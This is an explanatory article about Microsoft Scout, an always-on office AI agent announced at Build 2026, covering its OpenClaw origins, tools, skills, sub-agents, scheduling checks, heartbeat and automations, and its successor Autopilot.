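# Microsoft Scout, the always-on work agent launched at Build 2026

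## What Microsoft announced at Build and what it built on

Microsoft Scout is a personal AI agent for office work. Microsoft announced it on 2 June 2026 in San Francisco at Build, its yearly conference for software developers. Scout keeps running between requests, learns its user's habits, and acts on email, calendars and files within limits that the user and the employer set. Since 25 September 2026 Microsoft has called the product Autopilot, which can be confusing because in June "Autopilots" meant a whole category of agents, of which Scout was the first.

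Microsoft 365 is the subscription that gives organisations Microsoft's office software, which includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint for documents, Outlook for email and calendars, Teams for chat and meetings, and OneDrive and SharePoint for files. A company that uses all of it keeps much of the written record of its work on Microsoft's servers. An assistant that can read that record could be very useful, but the same access could also let it do a lot of damage.

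An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions toward a goal, as well as answering questions. If someone asks a plain chatbot to arrange a meeting, it drafts an invitation for them to copy and send. An agent with access to the attendees' calendars can look for a free hour and send the invitation itself. Both rely on a language model, a program that produces text, but an agent also has software that carries out the steps the model chooses.

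### What Scout was supposed to do

Omar Shahine, the corporate vice president in charge of Scout, set out Microsoft's claims in its launch post. Most of them concern office coordination. Scout would schedule meetings across time zones, flag the important ones and produce the materials its user needs to prepare. It would spot upcoming deliverables and block time in the calendar to finish them. It would also identify risks, such as a stalled decision, before they held up other work. In a longer article in Microsoft's developer magazine, Shahine and the engineer Jakob Werner described how this should work in practice. The agent would notice that a calendar is overbooked and propose specific changes before the week begins, or find a stalled decision and draft a follow-up message.

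Journalists who spoke to Shahine reported more uses for Scout, with more domestic ones among them. In *Microsoft Scout is a new AI personal assistant built on OpenClaw*, Warren (2026) described an assistant that checks local traffic against the calendar and suggests when to leave for a school pickup or a dinner. Shahine told Warren that customers should expect "a phone call from this assistant". Semafor's *Microsoft launches AI assistant powered by OpenClaw* mentioned ordering lunch from Chipotle and filing expenses, though Semafor was sceptical about the expenses. In an interview with Wired, which also appears as AI News' *Meet Microsoft Scout, Your AI Coworker That Never Logs Off* (2026), Shahine compared the arrangement to employment, saying "Your company essentially hires your assistant".

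According to Runtime's *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad*, users give their Scout a name and some direction on its tasks, much as they would brief a new intern, and then write to it in Teams or by email. Shahine told Runtime that Scout's distinguishing feature was that people talk to it in the same program they use to talk to each other.

Microsoft offered little evidence on the day that Scout did these things well. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, introduced Scout in the opening keynote with a short film of it joining group chats in Teams and handling email threads in Outlook. McCall (2026), in *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams*, also reports a demonstration in which Scout prepared an entire quarterly review. The launch post contains no measurements, and Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* noted that Microsoft had not given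 full details of the agent. Shahine was fairly open about Scout's flaws. McCall, citing the Wired interview, reports that Shahine's own Scout, which he named Sebastian, had recently sent an email that was "just one big run-on sentence, no formatting". The June list is best read as a description of what Microsoft wanted Scout to do.

### Who could get it that day

Nadella told the audience that customers on "Copilot Frontier" could try Scout immediately, meaning the Frontier program, which gives enrolled customers early access to Microsoft's experimental AI products. Under the terms in the launch post, an organisation also had to configure a policy in Intune, Microsoft's software for managing staff computers and phones, and formally attest that it was opting in. Each user needed a licence for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. InfoQ's *Microsoft Scout, New Enterprise Autopilot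 Built on OpenClaw, Announced at Build 2026* (2026) specifies a Business or Enterprise licence. This was an odd requirement for a product aimed at people who schedule meetings and file expenses, and it probably skewed the first outside users towards software developers. Warren adds that the release covered only Frontier customers in the United States.

The software these customers could install was also narrower than the product in the launch post, where Shahine wrote that Scout "operates across cloud, desktop, and web". Microsoft released a desktop application on 2 June. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) contrasted it with Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat assistant. The assistant runs in the cloud, while Scout ran locally and could reach the computer's own files. Microsoft's preview documentation likewise describes a desktop application that acts on a user's files, shell (the computer's command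 line), browser and Microsoft 365. Warren reported that an always-on Scout running in the cloud was still the goal, with a limited preview of the cloud version to follow in the coming months and a broader release after that.

### What Microsoft meant by "Autopilots"

The launch post defines Autopilots as agents that are always on, act on a user's behalf and "work autonomously, with their own identity". This definition distinguishes them from Copilot Chat and Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft already sold. Copilot Chat responds when a user prompts it, and Copilot Cowork completes one delegated task. Smith (2026), in *With 'Autopilots,' Microsoft Delivers Enterprise-Grade AI Agents Tapping OpenClaw*, ranks Autopilots as the most autonomous of the three because they act without anyone invoking them. Having its own identity means that an agent has its own account in the company's directory, so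 a log can show which actions were the agent's.

Nadella put it more loosely on stage. "We can think of autopilots as enterprise-grade Claws," he said, then described "autonomous, long-running agents with full enterprise compliance that run in your tenant". A claw, in the slang of early 2026, is an agent of the kind the open-source program OpenClaw made popular. A tenant is the part of Microsoft's cloud that holds one customer's accounts and data, separate from other customers'. (A machine transcript of the keynote, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), wrongly has "CLIs" in place of "Claws"; both Smith and Moore (2026), in *'A new category of agents'*, quote the line with "Claws", and it makes little sense otherwise.) Nadella added that autopilots could have a name, a personality, connections to other software, and a memory.

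Microsoft pitched Scout as a type of agent that enthusiasts were already running at home, with the controls that a company's IT department expects. Nadella said Scout would come by default in the Copilot app, and that customers would be able to build more Autopilots alongside it to form a "digital team".

Earlier in the same keynote, a presenter gave some idea of what these might be by showing an agent she had built with Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. She had placed it in her team's group chat, where it summarised what she had missed that morning. She called it an "autopilot agent" because it had its own identity and software licence, and said that every such agent needs an administrator's approval before it can start work. Her agent served a whole team, whereas Scout is a personal assistant to one employee, so statements about Autopilots in general in Microsoft's June material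 may not be true of Scout.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free program that turns a language model into a personal agent. It runs on a machine the user controls, such as a laptop or rented server, and the user instructs it through chat apps like WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or Teams. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a weekend project.

OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025, as Runtime reports, although in mid-February 2026 MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* put the launch "barely a month ago". The developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the history of the project's README, the introductory page of a code repository, and found the earliest version on 24 November 2025. The software was then called Warelay and only relayed WhatsApp messages. The README's heading changed to CLAWDIS on 3 December, and the words "Personal AI Assistant" were added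 on 19 December. The name became Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Someone who first encountered the program as Clawdbot could easily have thought it began in January.

Steinberger had called his assistant Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's AI model Claude, and changed the name after Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. He and his users picked Moltbot in a brainstorm at five in the morning, but he dropped it within days because, as he wrote on OpenClaw's blog, it "never quite rolled off the tongue".

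By then the project was already famous. *Agents Unleashed*, a newsletter article from early 2026, traces the surge in attention to a late January post on the technology forum Hacker News. When Steinberger announced the final name at the end of that month, he reported over 100,000 stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a bookmark, and developers treat the total as a measure of popularity) and two million visitors in a single week. Two weeks later, Willison (2026) reported 196,000 stars and 10,000 code changes from 600 contributors.

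OpenClaw attracted users partly because it did errands. Channel Africa reported that fans used it to manage email, deal with insurers and check in for flights. They could do this from a chat app they already had open, with the software and its files on their own machine. Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and humans are supposed only to watch, also helped publicise OpenClaw. It opened on 28 January, and the two went viral together.

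Companies were slower to adopt OpenClaw. An agent with broad access to someone's accounts exposes a lot to attackers, and Semafor reported that most firms were waiting for developers to fix OpenClaw's security weaknesses. Warren points out that Nadella had compared the technology to a virus only months before Build. In his January post, Steinberger reminded users that prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in an email or web page as an instruction, was still unsolved across the industry.

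In mid-February OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hired Steinberger but did not buy OpenClaw, his software. Some later reports are unclear about this. McCall, for instance, writes that OpenAI "acquired" the founder. "OpenClaw will move to a foundation and stay open and independent," Steinberger wrote in announcing the move. He said he could see the project becoming a huge company, but he had already spent 13 years building one and did not want to do it again. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that OpenClaw would live in a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support.

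Although OpenClaw is formally independent, OpenAI remains close to the project. It was already a sponsor when Steinberger joined. The foundation's launch post, published on OpenClaw's blog after Build, lists OpenAI as a major donor and describes Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI led by Steinberger that works on shared improvements to the software. Still, OpenClaw's licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code, so Microsoft didn't need permission to build on it.

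According to Warren, Microsoft chose to contribute to OpenClaw instead of splitting off its own version. The launch post names one contribution, a feature that lets organisations check whether their OpenClaw installations meet their own security and compliance rules. Steinberger, by then an OpenAI employee, also appeared on stage at Build to present an app that runs OpenClaw on Windows inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. "You can totally run OpenClaw inside your company now," Smith quotes him as saying. That app is OpenClaw itself and is separate from Scout.

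### From Lobster to Clawpilot

Scout grew out of two earlier Microsoft projects, one of which began as a personal project. Shahine, who joined the company in 1999, ran OneDrive and SharePoint, then Word, before taking over Scout. Early in 2026 he wondered whether OpenClaw had any practical use, and in his spare time he built an assistant on it for his family. He called it Lobster, after OpenClaw's mascot. It handled travel plans and sent the family reminders, and it had its own Apple ID and email address so that he could text it from any device. Lobster started as three agents, each with its own security profile and tools, and eight weeks later it had nine. Shahine showed it to an internal group called AI Accelerator, which led to a new job bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365 under the name Project Lobster.

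Werner, meanwhile, was building a desktop agent that anyone at Microsoft could use for work. Colleagues knew it as Clawpilot, and thousands of them downloaded it within a couple of weeks. He soon joined Shahine's small team, which named itself after the film *Ocean's 11*. Its members had no executive assistant, so they used the prototypes all day instead. Staff elsewhere at Microsoft sent in so many code changes that reviewing them became a job in itself. The team rejected some changes, including some of Shahine's.

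The pilot was already known outside Microsoft by the time of Build. Shahine's *Press*, a list of coverage on his website, includes an article that he credits with the first detailed look at Project Lobster and ClawPilot. 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant*, published just after the announcement, dates the internal pilot to March 2026 and quotes a planning document whose first phase is "Make people addicted".

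By launch, more than 3,000 Microsoft employees were using the desktop app, according to Warren, and Konduparty gives the same figure for staff testing early versions. They used it to schedule meetings, book travel, fill out forms and handle paperwork, and many used it to keep track of their tasks at work or at home. That is a respectable number for a pilot of about three months, but these employees chose to install a colleague's experimental tool, and their company was about to sell it. Neither report indicates how many were still using it after the first week or how often it made mistakes.

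It is unclear whether the desktop preview that customers received in June runs on OpenClaw. Shahine built Lobster on OpenClaw, but Microsoft's article describes Clawpilot, the desktop app, as "inspired by" it. Shahine explained to Warren how Microsoft keeps OpenClaw separate from customers' data, but he was describing a cloud sandbox, and customers did not receive the cloud version in June. In its launch post, Microsoft describes Scout as "powered by OpenClaw" without distinguishing the desktop preview from the cloud service that was to follow.

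## How Scout carries out a request

The version of Scout that customers could install in June is a program that runs on the user's computer, under Windows 11 or macOS 12 and later. The language model that decides what to do runs on servers that the program reaches over the internet. The model picks a step, the program carries it out on the user's computer and sends the result back, and the model picks the next step. According to Microsoft's FAQ, if the connection drops, Scout pauses until the connection returns and keeps the work it has already done.

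### From a sentence to an action

According to Microsoft's setup guide, the user must sign in to two accounts before making a first request. The Microsoft 365 account gives Scout access to email, calendar, chats and files. The GitHub account, which must have a GitHub Copilot licence, gives it access to a language model. The user also picks a workspace, the folder where Scout reads and writes files. Microsoft recommends one that already holds active projects. If Scout writes a memo, it saves it there as an ordinary Word document. Scout needs the user's permission to access files elsewhere on the computer.

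The user types a request into a chat window. The language model can act on the request only by calling a tool, which is an operation the desktop program can perform, such as searching a folder or creating a calendar event. The model writes the tool's name and the details, the program runs the tool, and the model receives the result. The available tools are listed in the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that accompanies the conversation. Users can switch off a whole category of tools, such as the browser, which removes those tools from the system prompt, according to Microsoft's user guide.

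The window shows tool calls as they happen, along with any requests for approval and any files Scout has made. Users can send more messages while Scout works. It queues them, handles them in order and changes course if a new message requires it. When Scout lacks information, it asks a question and offers a set of answers to choose from. The user can skip the question, and Scout then continues with the information it has.

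Susanth Sutheesh, a blogger who had used the app since it was called Clawpilot, published screenshots of several such runs. In one, from Sutheesh (2026), *Microsoft Scout — All 7 Bundled Skills Explained*, the request was to read a spreadsheet of invented training costs, find the three largest categories of spending, and write a one-page Word memo recommending changes for the next year. The model spent 19 seconds planning. The program then ran six tools in a row. Two loaded written instructions for handling Excel and Word files, and four ran commands in PowerShell, a command line for Windows. The model then reported that the top three categories made up 43% of the $71,455 total. It began writing a small program to generate the Word file, and planned to check the file afterwards.

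Scout writes code that builds the document, rather than opening Word and typing as a person would. Most users will never look at that code. The method suits memos and spreadsheets well because the result is a normal file that the user can correct by hand.

### The tools

Scout's file tools read, create and edit files, and can search the workspace by file name or content without a network connection. Supported formats include Word, PDF, audio and video. The shell tool lets Scout run commands on the machine, such as those for installing software, running a script or testing a program. Some commands run immediately, others need the user's approval, and Scout blocks a few destructive ones.

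For the web, Scout uses Playwright, a toolkit that lets software operate a browser. It can open a page, click buttons, fill in forms, upload files and take screenshots. Sutheesh warns that the browser is a real, visible one, and that people are startled the first time it opens and Scout starts clicking through a form, even if they asked for it.

A browser is slower and more fragile than a direct connection between two programs, but it works on sites that offer no such connection. According to Sutheesh, Microsoft's shared-document app Loop has no public interface for other software, so Scout edits Loop pages by clicking through them. In another of Sutheesh's tests, Playwright couldn't start because Microsoft's Edge browser was already running with the same user profile. The model generated a plan to retry and, if that failed, to fetch the page without a browser.

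Scout connects directly to email, calendar, Teams and OneDrive. Microsoft's guide describes a set of tools, with names beginning "m365_", that can reply to an email, decline a meeting, post in a Teams chat or upload a file to OneDrive. For questions that span several of these services, such as what a colleague has said about a deadline across all channels, Scout uses Work IQ, Microsoft's layer for drawing context from an organisation's data.

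Users can also add their own tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI programs to other software. Software that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. The version Sutheesh installed came with MCP servers for Work IQ and Playwright, and users could connect others running on their own machine or on another company's servers. By default, Scout waits about 60 seconds for a tool to respond, according to draft notes Field Journal, the blog that published Sutheesh's guides. Users can raise the limit for slow tools.

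### OpenClaw, GitHub Copilot and the models

Microsoft has described Scout's underlying software in two ways. Its launch post describes Scout as "powered by OpenClaw", and in its developer magazine Microsoft goes a little further, writing that Scout "combines OpenClaw code" with Microsoft's identity and security systems. In the desktop app's documentation, however, Microsoft states that Scout is built on the GitHub Copilot SDK. This software development kit is ready-made code that programmers can build into their own products, and it contains the agent behind GitHub Copilot.

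In August, Microsoft (2026) described on a developer blog how another of its products uses the kit. Copilot runs the "agent loop" there, which means it calls the model, invokes the tools, plans, and keeps track of the session. It also comes with tools for running shell commands, reading and writing files, fetching web pages and connecting to MCP servers. These tools cover most of what Scout's desktop app does outside Microsoft 365. The June preview of Scout very probably uses Copilot's loop too, because Microsoft would have had little reason to put the kit into Scout and then write a second loop.

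Scout also reads users' own skills from the same folder as GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, which Sutheesh noticed when some existing skills carried over. Every model call counts against the user's GitHub Copilot account, and Shahine told Semafor that the preview would use the monthly credits in customers' Copilot subscriptions.

OpenClaw's contribution is harder to determine. Sutheesh (2026), in *Microsoft Scout — The Complete Guide*, accepts the launch post's account and finds that anyone who has used OpenClaw at home will recognise how Scout works: skills are text files, extra tools come through MCP, and the agent can run on a schedule. But Microsoft could have copied these design features without using any of OpenClaw's code.

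The magazine article describes an agent running inside a container, a sealed-off compartment for software, which Microsoft treats as untrusted. The credentials and rules stay outside the container, where the agent can't alter them. The guides to the desktop app don't mention a container or attribute any part of the app to OpenClaw. The article's description fits the cloud service that Microsoft was still preparing in June. The most likely explanation is that the desktop preview follows OpenClaw's design and the cloud version uses some of its code, though Microsoft hasn't described it that way.

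Microsoft's guides to the June preview don't name the models either. Users can choose a default model in the settings. According to Sutheesh, they choose from a list that Microsoft has approved, and administrators can block particular models or providers. The requests go through GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft warns that it may pass them to other companies' models outside Microsoft 365. Two colleagues who type the same sentence may get different results because they have picked different models, so accounts of how good Scout is may depend on which model the writer used.

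### Skills

A general-purpose model's training may cover roughly what a status report is, but not how a particular employee likes theirs. Scout fills this gap with a skill, a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a short description of what the skill is for, followed by instructions in plain language with light formatting.

Microsoft's example is a skill for weekly reports. Its description reads "Generates a weekly status report from my recent activity." The instructions below it have Scout go through the past week's sent emails, calendar events and completed tasks, then write a summary by project, with the main decisions, obstacles and next steps. The skill requires no code. The user saves the file in a folder called "weekly-report", and Scout finds it at the start of the next conversation.

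The user doesn't need to name a skill, because the model matches the request against the skills' descriptions and loads the one that fits. GitHub's *Agent Skills*, a set of guidelines for writing skills, uses the term "progressive loading" for adding a skill's full instructions to the conversation only when they are relevant. A model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so loading dozens of skills together would leave too little room for the request. If a skill's description is vague, the model may not load it even when it would help.

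The format also works outside Scout. *Give Your Agents Domain Expertise with Agent Skills in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Menshykh, 2026) describes it as open, and GitHub's guidelines list several Copilot tools that can read the same files.

Scout looks for skills in three places:

| Kind of skill | Where it is kept | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled | Installed with the app | Microsoft updates it with new releases |
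| Workspace | `~/.copilot/m-skills/` | Scout copies it to the user's other devices |
| Global user | `~/.copilot/skills/` | It stays on one computer and works in every conversation there |

The tilde stands for the user's home folder. The names are confusing because "workspace" skills aren't stored in the workspace folder, and "global" skills stay on a single machine.

Microsoft's documentation lists five bundled skills, for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Loop and interactive web pages such as dashboards. Sutheesh found seven on disk. One of the extra skills draws diagrams, and the other prepares expense reports, a task Semafor was sceptical about in June. The expense skill takes receipts, fills in the form in Microsoft's expense software through the browser, and tries to match each item to a charge on the company credit card. It then stops, and the user submits the report. When asked to describe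 its plan without carrying it out, Scout listed nine steps, the last of which included a rule against clicking Submit.

Sutheesh presents this sensible rule as a safeguard, but a skill is only text that the model reads and usually follows. The file cannot itself prevent a click, whereas blocking a command or requiring approval can. The same is true of skills that users write or download, which Microsoft does not check.

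### Sub-agents

Some requests involve a lot of reading or waiting. For these Scout can start sub-agents, which are further agents that each take on part of the job in the background. Microsoft's guide lists five kinds:

| Sub-agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Explore | Reads through a body of program code to find out how it works |
| Task | Builds and tests software, and installs what it needs |
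| Code review | Looks for bugs and security problems in changes to code |
| Research | Searches the web and code repositories and returns findings with citations |
| General-purpose | Uses the full set of tools for complex work with many steps |

The main agent gives each sub-agent specific instructions. The sub-agents work separately, and Scout incorporates their results into the conversation when they finish. The user can explicitly ask Scout to delegate, for instance by telling it to research one question while it starts on something else.

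Sub-agents save time, and because each has its own context, the forty web pages one looked through don't fill up the main conversation. But the main agent works from the sub-agent's report. If a research agent misreads a source, the error can reach the user in a confidently worded summary, which is a good reason to open the citations.

Three of the five kinds are useful only to programmers, and so is part of a fourth. This fits with Scout being built on a tool for programmers.

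### A meeting on Thursday at 2 PM

One sample request in Microsoft's guide is "Schedule a 30-minute sync with the design team on Thursday at 2 PM." The guide lists four things Scout does automatically when scheduling a meeting. The guide doesn't give their order or show a complete run, but the order mostly follows from what each step needs.

The sentence gives the model a length, a day, a time and a purpose. It doesn't give the email addresses Scout needs to look at calendars or send invitations, so the first tool call looks up the names in the organisation's directory. "Alex Kim" is easy to find if the company employs only one, but "the design team" might be a group with its own directory entry, everyone who reports to the head of design, or four people the user has in mind. Scout can look up reporting relationships and ask the user a multiple-choice question, but Microsoft doesn't explain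 how it decides between guessing and asking. In Sutheesh's test of the Loop skill, Scout found six workspaces, none with the expected name, and asked the user to choose from a list.

Scout then uses a tool to retrieve those people's calendar data, and the model checks whether they are all free from 2:00 to 2:30 on Thursday. If they are, the remaining checks will find no problems.

If one designer has marked the whole week as out of office, Scout should not treat Thursday at 2 PM as open, because it respects such blocks. The user should decide whether to meet without that designer or pick another day. Scout can help find another day by searching for times when several people are free.

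Scout asks the user about tentative or unaccepted events before it offers those times for a meeting. For example, the user may have an unanswered invitation to a supplier's presentation on Thursday at 2 PM. An ordinary scheduling program has to count that half hour as either free or busy, and either could be wrong. If the user tells Scout that the presentation doesn't matter, the meeting can go ahead.

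Scout then prepares the event, with a title, start and end times, and a guest list. Creating the event will send invitations to other people, and under the setup guide's rules Scout must get the user's confirmation before any action of that kind. Once the user approves, Scout passes the event to Microsoft 365, the invitations go out, and Scout reports back in the chat.

Someone who knows the team's names could do all this in Outlook in about a minute, so Scout adds little when the time is fixed and the group is familiar. It is more useful for looser requests, such as finding any half hour next week that suits six people, though these also give it more chances to make a mistake.

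### Documented limits

Microsoft's page on responsible use warns that Scout may misinterpret ambiguous or overly broad instructions and take actions the user did not intend. In one harmless case, Sutheesh asked for a five-slide presentation, then described a title slide and five more. Scout made six slides, which was probably the better reading, though the request supported both. The user can delete an extra slide, but if Scout misinterprets "the design team", it could send an invitation to thirty people.

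Microsoft also warns that complex tasks with many dependent steps "might not always complete as expected". This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent that stops halfway may already have made changes. It might have moved a meeting without telling the guests, or created three of five files. The user can pause or cancel Scout to stop further steps, but this doesn't recall emails it has already sent.

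Scout's searches may also return inaccurate information from the workspace or Microsoft 365, particularly when the source material is incomplete or out of date. For example, if a colleague doesn't keep their calendar current, it will show free time that doesn't exist, and Scout can't detect the error.

Microsoft advises users to give specific instructions, keep tasks simple where possible, test complicated ones thoroughly, and treat all documents, messages and code as drafts. It rules out uses that need guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings and medical decisions. The same page lists task completion among the things Microsoft measures but gives no figures, so a customer in June couldn't tell from it how often multi-step tasks failed.

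### What moved to the cloud

The June preview depended on the user's computer. It couldn't do much once the user shut the computer down, which is a weakness in an agent meant to be always on.

Copilot Autopilot, Scout's successor, which Microsoft announced on 25 September, runs in the cloud. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’*, reported that it has its own identity, memory and workspace, and keeps working when its user is away. Microsoft began rolling it out to Frontier customers on 17 November. Three days later, *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* described "dedicated cloud compute" for each Autopilot, in effect a computer in Microsoft's data centres that stays on when the user's laptop is off.

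The browser also moved from the user's screen to what Microsoft calls a Remote Computer. In Microsoft's November demonstration, Autopilot collects receipts from the inbox, builds an expense report, and enters each item in a web application on that computer. It then checks with the user and submits the report, whereas the June skill always left the user to submit it.

Administrators can still let Autopilot's sessions run on company-managed computers as well as in the cloud, or they can restrict sessions to the cloud. With the cloud-only setting, Autopilot presumably can't reach a file stored only on someone's laptop, although the June app could if the file was in its workspace. Files in OneDrive are available with either setting.

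People now reach the agent through the Copilot app, Teams and Outlook. It still uses skills, which Microsoft says can now produce Figma designs as well as Office documents. Plugins connect Autopilot to Work IQ, to other agents, and to business services from Microsoft and other companies. *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026) describes a demonstration at Ignite, Microsoft's November conference. An Autopilot called Sebastian, the same name Shahine's own Scout had in June, prepared 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them, and queued them for its user to edit.

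Microsoft now says more about the models in the Copilot app as a whole than it did in June. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes a feature called Auto, which picks a model for each task and decides how much effort to spend on it, weighing quality against speed and cost. Employees can also choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic if their employer allows it. Spataro, a Microsoft executive, doesn't specify which of these Autopilot uses. Autopilot evidently runs on more than one model, since its administrators can see a list of the top models in use.

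OpenClaw's role remains unclear. Constantin repeats a report by the news site GeekWire that Autopilot grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, while Quickenden describes the two as fundamentally different approaches. Both could be right, since Microsoft may have started by experimenting with OpenClaw and later built Autopilot on different software.

Microsoft shows Autopilot scheduling a group call after someone mentions it once in a Teams conversation. The four checks in the June guide apply to the desktop app, and the November introduction doesn't repeat them. It is safer to try Autopilot on a low-stakes meeting before relying on it to notice a colleague's out-of-office block.

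## How Scout works without being asked

Scout's June preview had two background features, heartbeat and automations, which both ran written instructions at times or under conditions that the user had set. This was simpler than the agent Microsoft's announcements suggested, which would watch the working day and step in whenever it saw a reason to. Microsoft wrote in its launch post that Autopilots "take action without needing to be prompted each time". In its blog post about Build, it went further and promised that Scout handles meeting preparation, scheduling conflicts and routine tasks "without asking".

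### Heartbeat

A language model produces text only when a program sends it input, so an agent that seems continuously active needs a program that keeps sending input. Scout's desktop app does this with Heartbeat, which runs the same prompt at a fixed interval. The model works through the prompt each time much as if the user had just typed it.

The user turns on heartbeat in its own panel and fills in four settings, according to Microsoft's user guide. The first is the prompt, which Microsoft advises writing "like a recurring instruction". The second is the interval, which can be 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour or two hours. The other two are the days of the week and the hours of the day when heartbeat is active. In its FAQ, Microsoft suggests using heartbeat to sort the inbox or check for schedule conflicts.

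Sutheesh, the blogger who tested Scout's skills, published a screenshot of his panel in June. His prompt, "check all my standups", had Scout read the Teams channels where his colleagues post progress updates. He set it to run every 30 minutes from 8 AM to 6 PM, seven days a week. Sutheesh recommends a 15-minute interval for someone on call for urgent faults. He writes that most users settle on 60 to 90 minutes, although Microsoft's guide lists no 90-minute setting.

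### What the interval means for an email

Suppose heartbeat checks the inbox every 15 minutes from 9 AM to 6 PM. That makes 36 intervals a day, or 180 in a five-day week. An email that arrives just after a check waits almost 15 minutes. If emails arrive evenly through the day, the average wait is 7.5 minutes.

| Interval | Checks per day | Checks per five-day week | Longest wait in working hours | Average wait |
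|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 36 | 180 | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 90 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 9 | 45 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 2 hours | 4 or 5 | 20 or 25 | 2 hours | 1 hour |

The last row is uncertain because nine hours doesn't divide evenly into two-hour intervals, and Microsoft doesn't specify whether the first check comes at 9 AM or one interval later, at 11 AM. There are five checks if it comes at 9 AM and four if it comes at 11 AM, with the last at 5 PM in both cases.

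The longest delays affect email that arrives after the day's last check. With two-hour checks, an email that arrives at 5:05 PM waits until 9 AM the next day, nearly 16 hours. On a Friday it waits until Monday morning, nearly 64 hours. A shorter interval barely helps. With checks every 15 minutes, the last one might be at 5:45 PM, and an email that arrives at 5:50 PM still waits more than 15 hours. For evening email, extending the working hours helps more than shortening the interval.

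Frequent checks are also mostly wasted. If a user receives three urgent emails a day, at least 33 of the 36 daily checks will find no new urgent email. Each check still costs money to run and gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

### One inbox check

Microsoft hasn't published a full record of a heartbeat run, but its guides and Sutheesh's account give enough detail to work through an example. Suppose the prompt is "Check my unread email and tell me about anything that needs an answer today", and the interval is 30 minutes. At 10:12 a supplier emails to ask whether to hold an order and wants an answer by 3 PM.

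Nothing happens until the next check at 10:30, when the app starts a run and sends the prompt to the model. The model calls the tool for reading email, and the app fetches the unread messages from Microsoft 365 and returns them. The model reads them and picks out the supplier's. The user never defined "needs an answer today", so the model has to judge that from the text, which is easy when a message states a deadline but harder when a manager writes "any thoughts on this?"

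If the prompt had also told Scout to reply, Scout would probably have skipped that step, because background work runs under stricter permissions and Scout skips actions that normally need approval. Here it only has to report. According to Sutheesh, the user sees a notification or a Teams message on returning to the computer, so a user in a meeting until noon may not learn until then about an email that Scout found at 10:30. The Heartbeat panel also logs the time and what Scout did, and the user can open the entry for full details.

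If Scout finds nothing worth flagging, the run ends silently. This spares the user up to 18 pointless notifications a day, but it makes silence hard to interpret. The inbox may contain nothing urgent, the model may have misjudged a message, or the check may never have run. The log should show whether the check ran, but the user can catch a misjudged message only by reading the inbox, which that heartbeat was meant to do for them.

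The supplier's email may still be unread at the 11:00 check, and Scout might report it again, because Microsoft doesn't explain whether a new run considers what the last one reported. A careful user would add a line to the prompt asking Scout to mention each email only once, then look at the log to see whether it works.

### Automations

Heartbeat has only one prompt, so a user who wants Scout to do several things at different times needs automations. Each automation is a task with its own name, prompt and trigger. The trigger can be a schedule, such as every Monday at 9 AM, or a condition, which runs the task when it becomes true. The user can also mark an automation as "one-shot", so that it runs once and then switches off. That would suit a request such as "tell me when the signed contract arrives".

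For the second kind of trigger, Scout apparently checks repeatedly whether a condition has become true, as it does with heartbeat. In Microsoft's guide, the user setting up a condition specifies "what to check and how often". Sutheesh describes this trigger as an event, such as a new email from a particular sender, which makes it sound immediate. If Scout checks once an hour, though, the contract could sit in the inbox for an hour before the automation runs.

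On 12 June Sutheesh had four automations:

| Automation | What it does | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Inbox Action Hub | Looks for emails that need action | Every day at 8 AM, 10 AM, noon, 2 PM and 4 PM |
| Atlas-GW Alerts Pulse | Checks alerts from a system he runs | Every day at 10 AM |
| Cosmos Standup | Prepares a briefing on one project | Weekdays at 8 AM |
| Repo Scan Standup | Looks for changes across his code repositories | Mondays at 9 AM |

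Together these run 48 times a week. His heartbeat settings would have added 140 more runs, but heartbeat was off that day, and he wrote that he turned it on only during busy stretches of a project. The inbox automation already checked his email every two hours for most of the day. For a user like this, heartbeat is a convenience for temporary, frequent checks, and automations handle most of the regular work.

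Users can edit, pause or delete an automation and review its past runs. They can also import automations from GitHub repositories. Somebody else has written the prompt in an imported automation, so the user should read it before letting it run unattended.

### Where the initiative came from

Little of this was spontaneous. In Sutheesh's screenshot, Scout's Activity page lists each scheduled automation with a countdown to its next run, such as "in 14h". He could see when Scout would next act, and he could open the automation to read the instruction it would follow.

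Users of the June app could get the calendar blocking promised in the launch post by writing a prompt for it and choosing how often it runs. Nothing in the user guide suggests that Scout would look for stalled decisions without being asked. In that guide, Microsoft describes Scout as acting "proactively" only when it saves useful information to memory, which it does while the user is working with it.

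The model still has some freedom within each run. If a user wrote "look through my week and deal with anything that might go wrong", the model would have to decide what counts as a problem and what to do about it. To the user, the result might look a lot like initiative. It would also be harder to predict than the result of a narrow prompt, which may be why Sutheesh's automations each have a specific job.

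The user prompts Scout once and the app repeats the prompt, so Microsoft's phrase "without needing to be prompted each time" is accurate if "each time" is read literally. "Without asking" implies more than the June app could do. However, Microsoft was describing a product that would also run in the cloud, and it called the desktop app an early experience.

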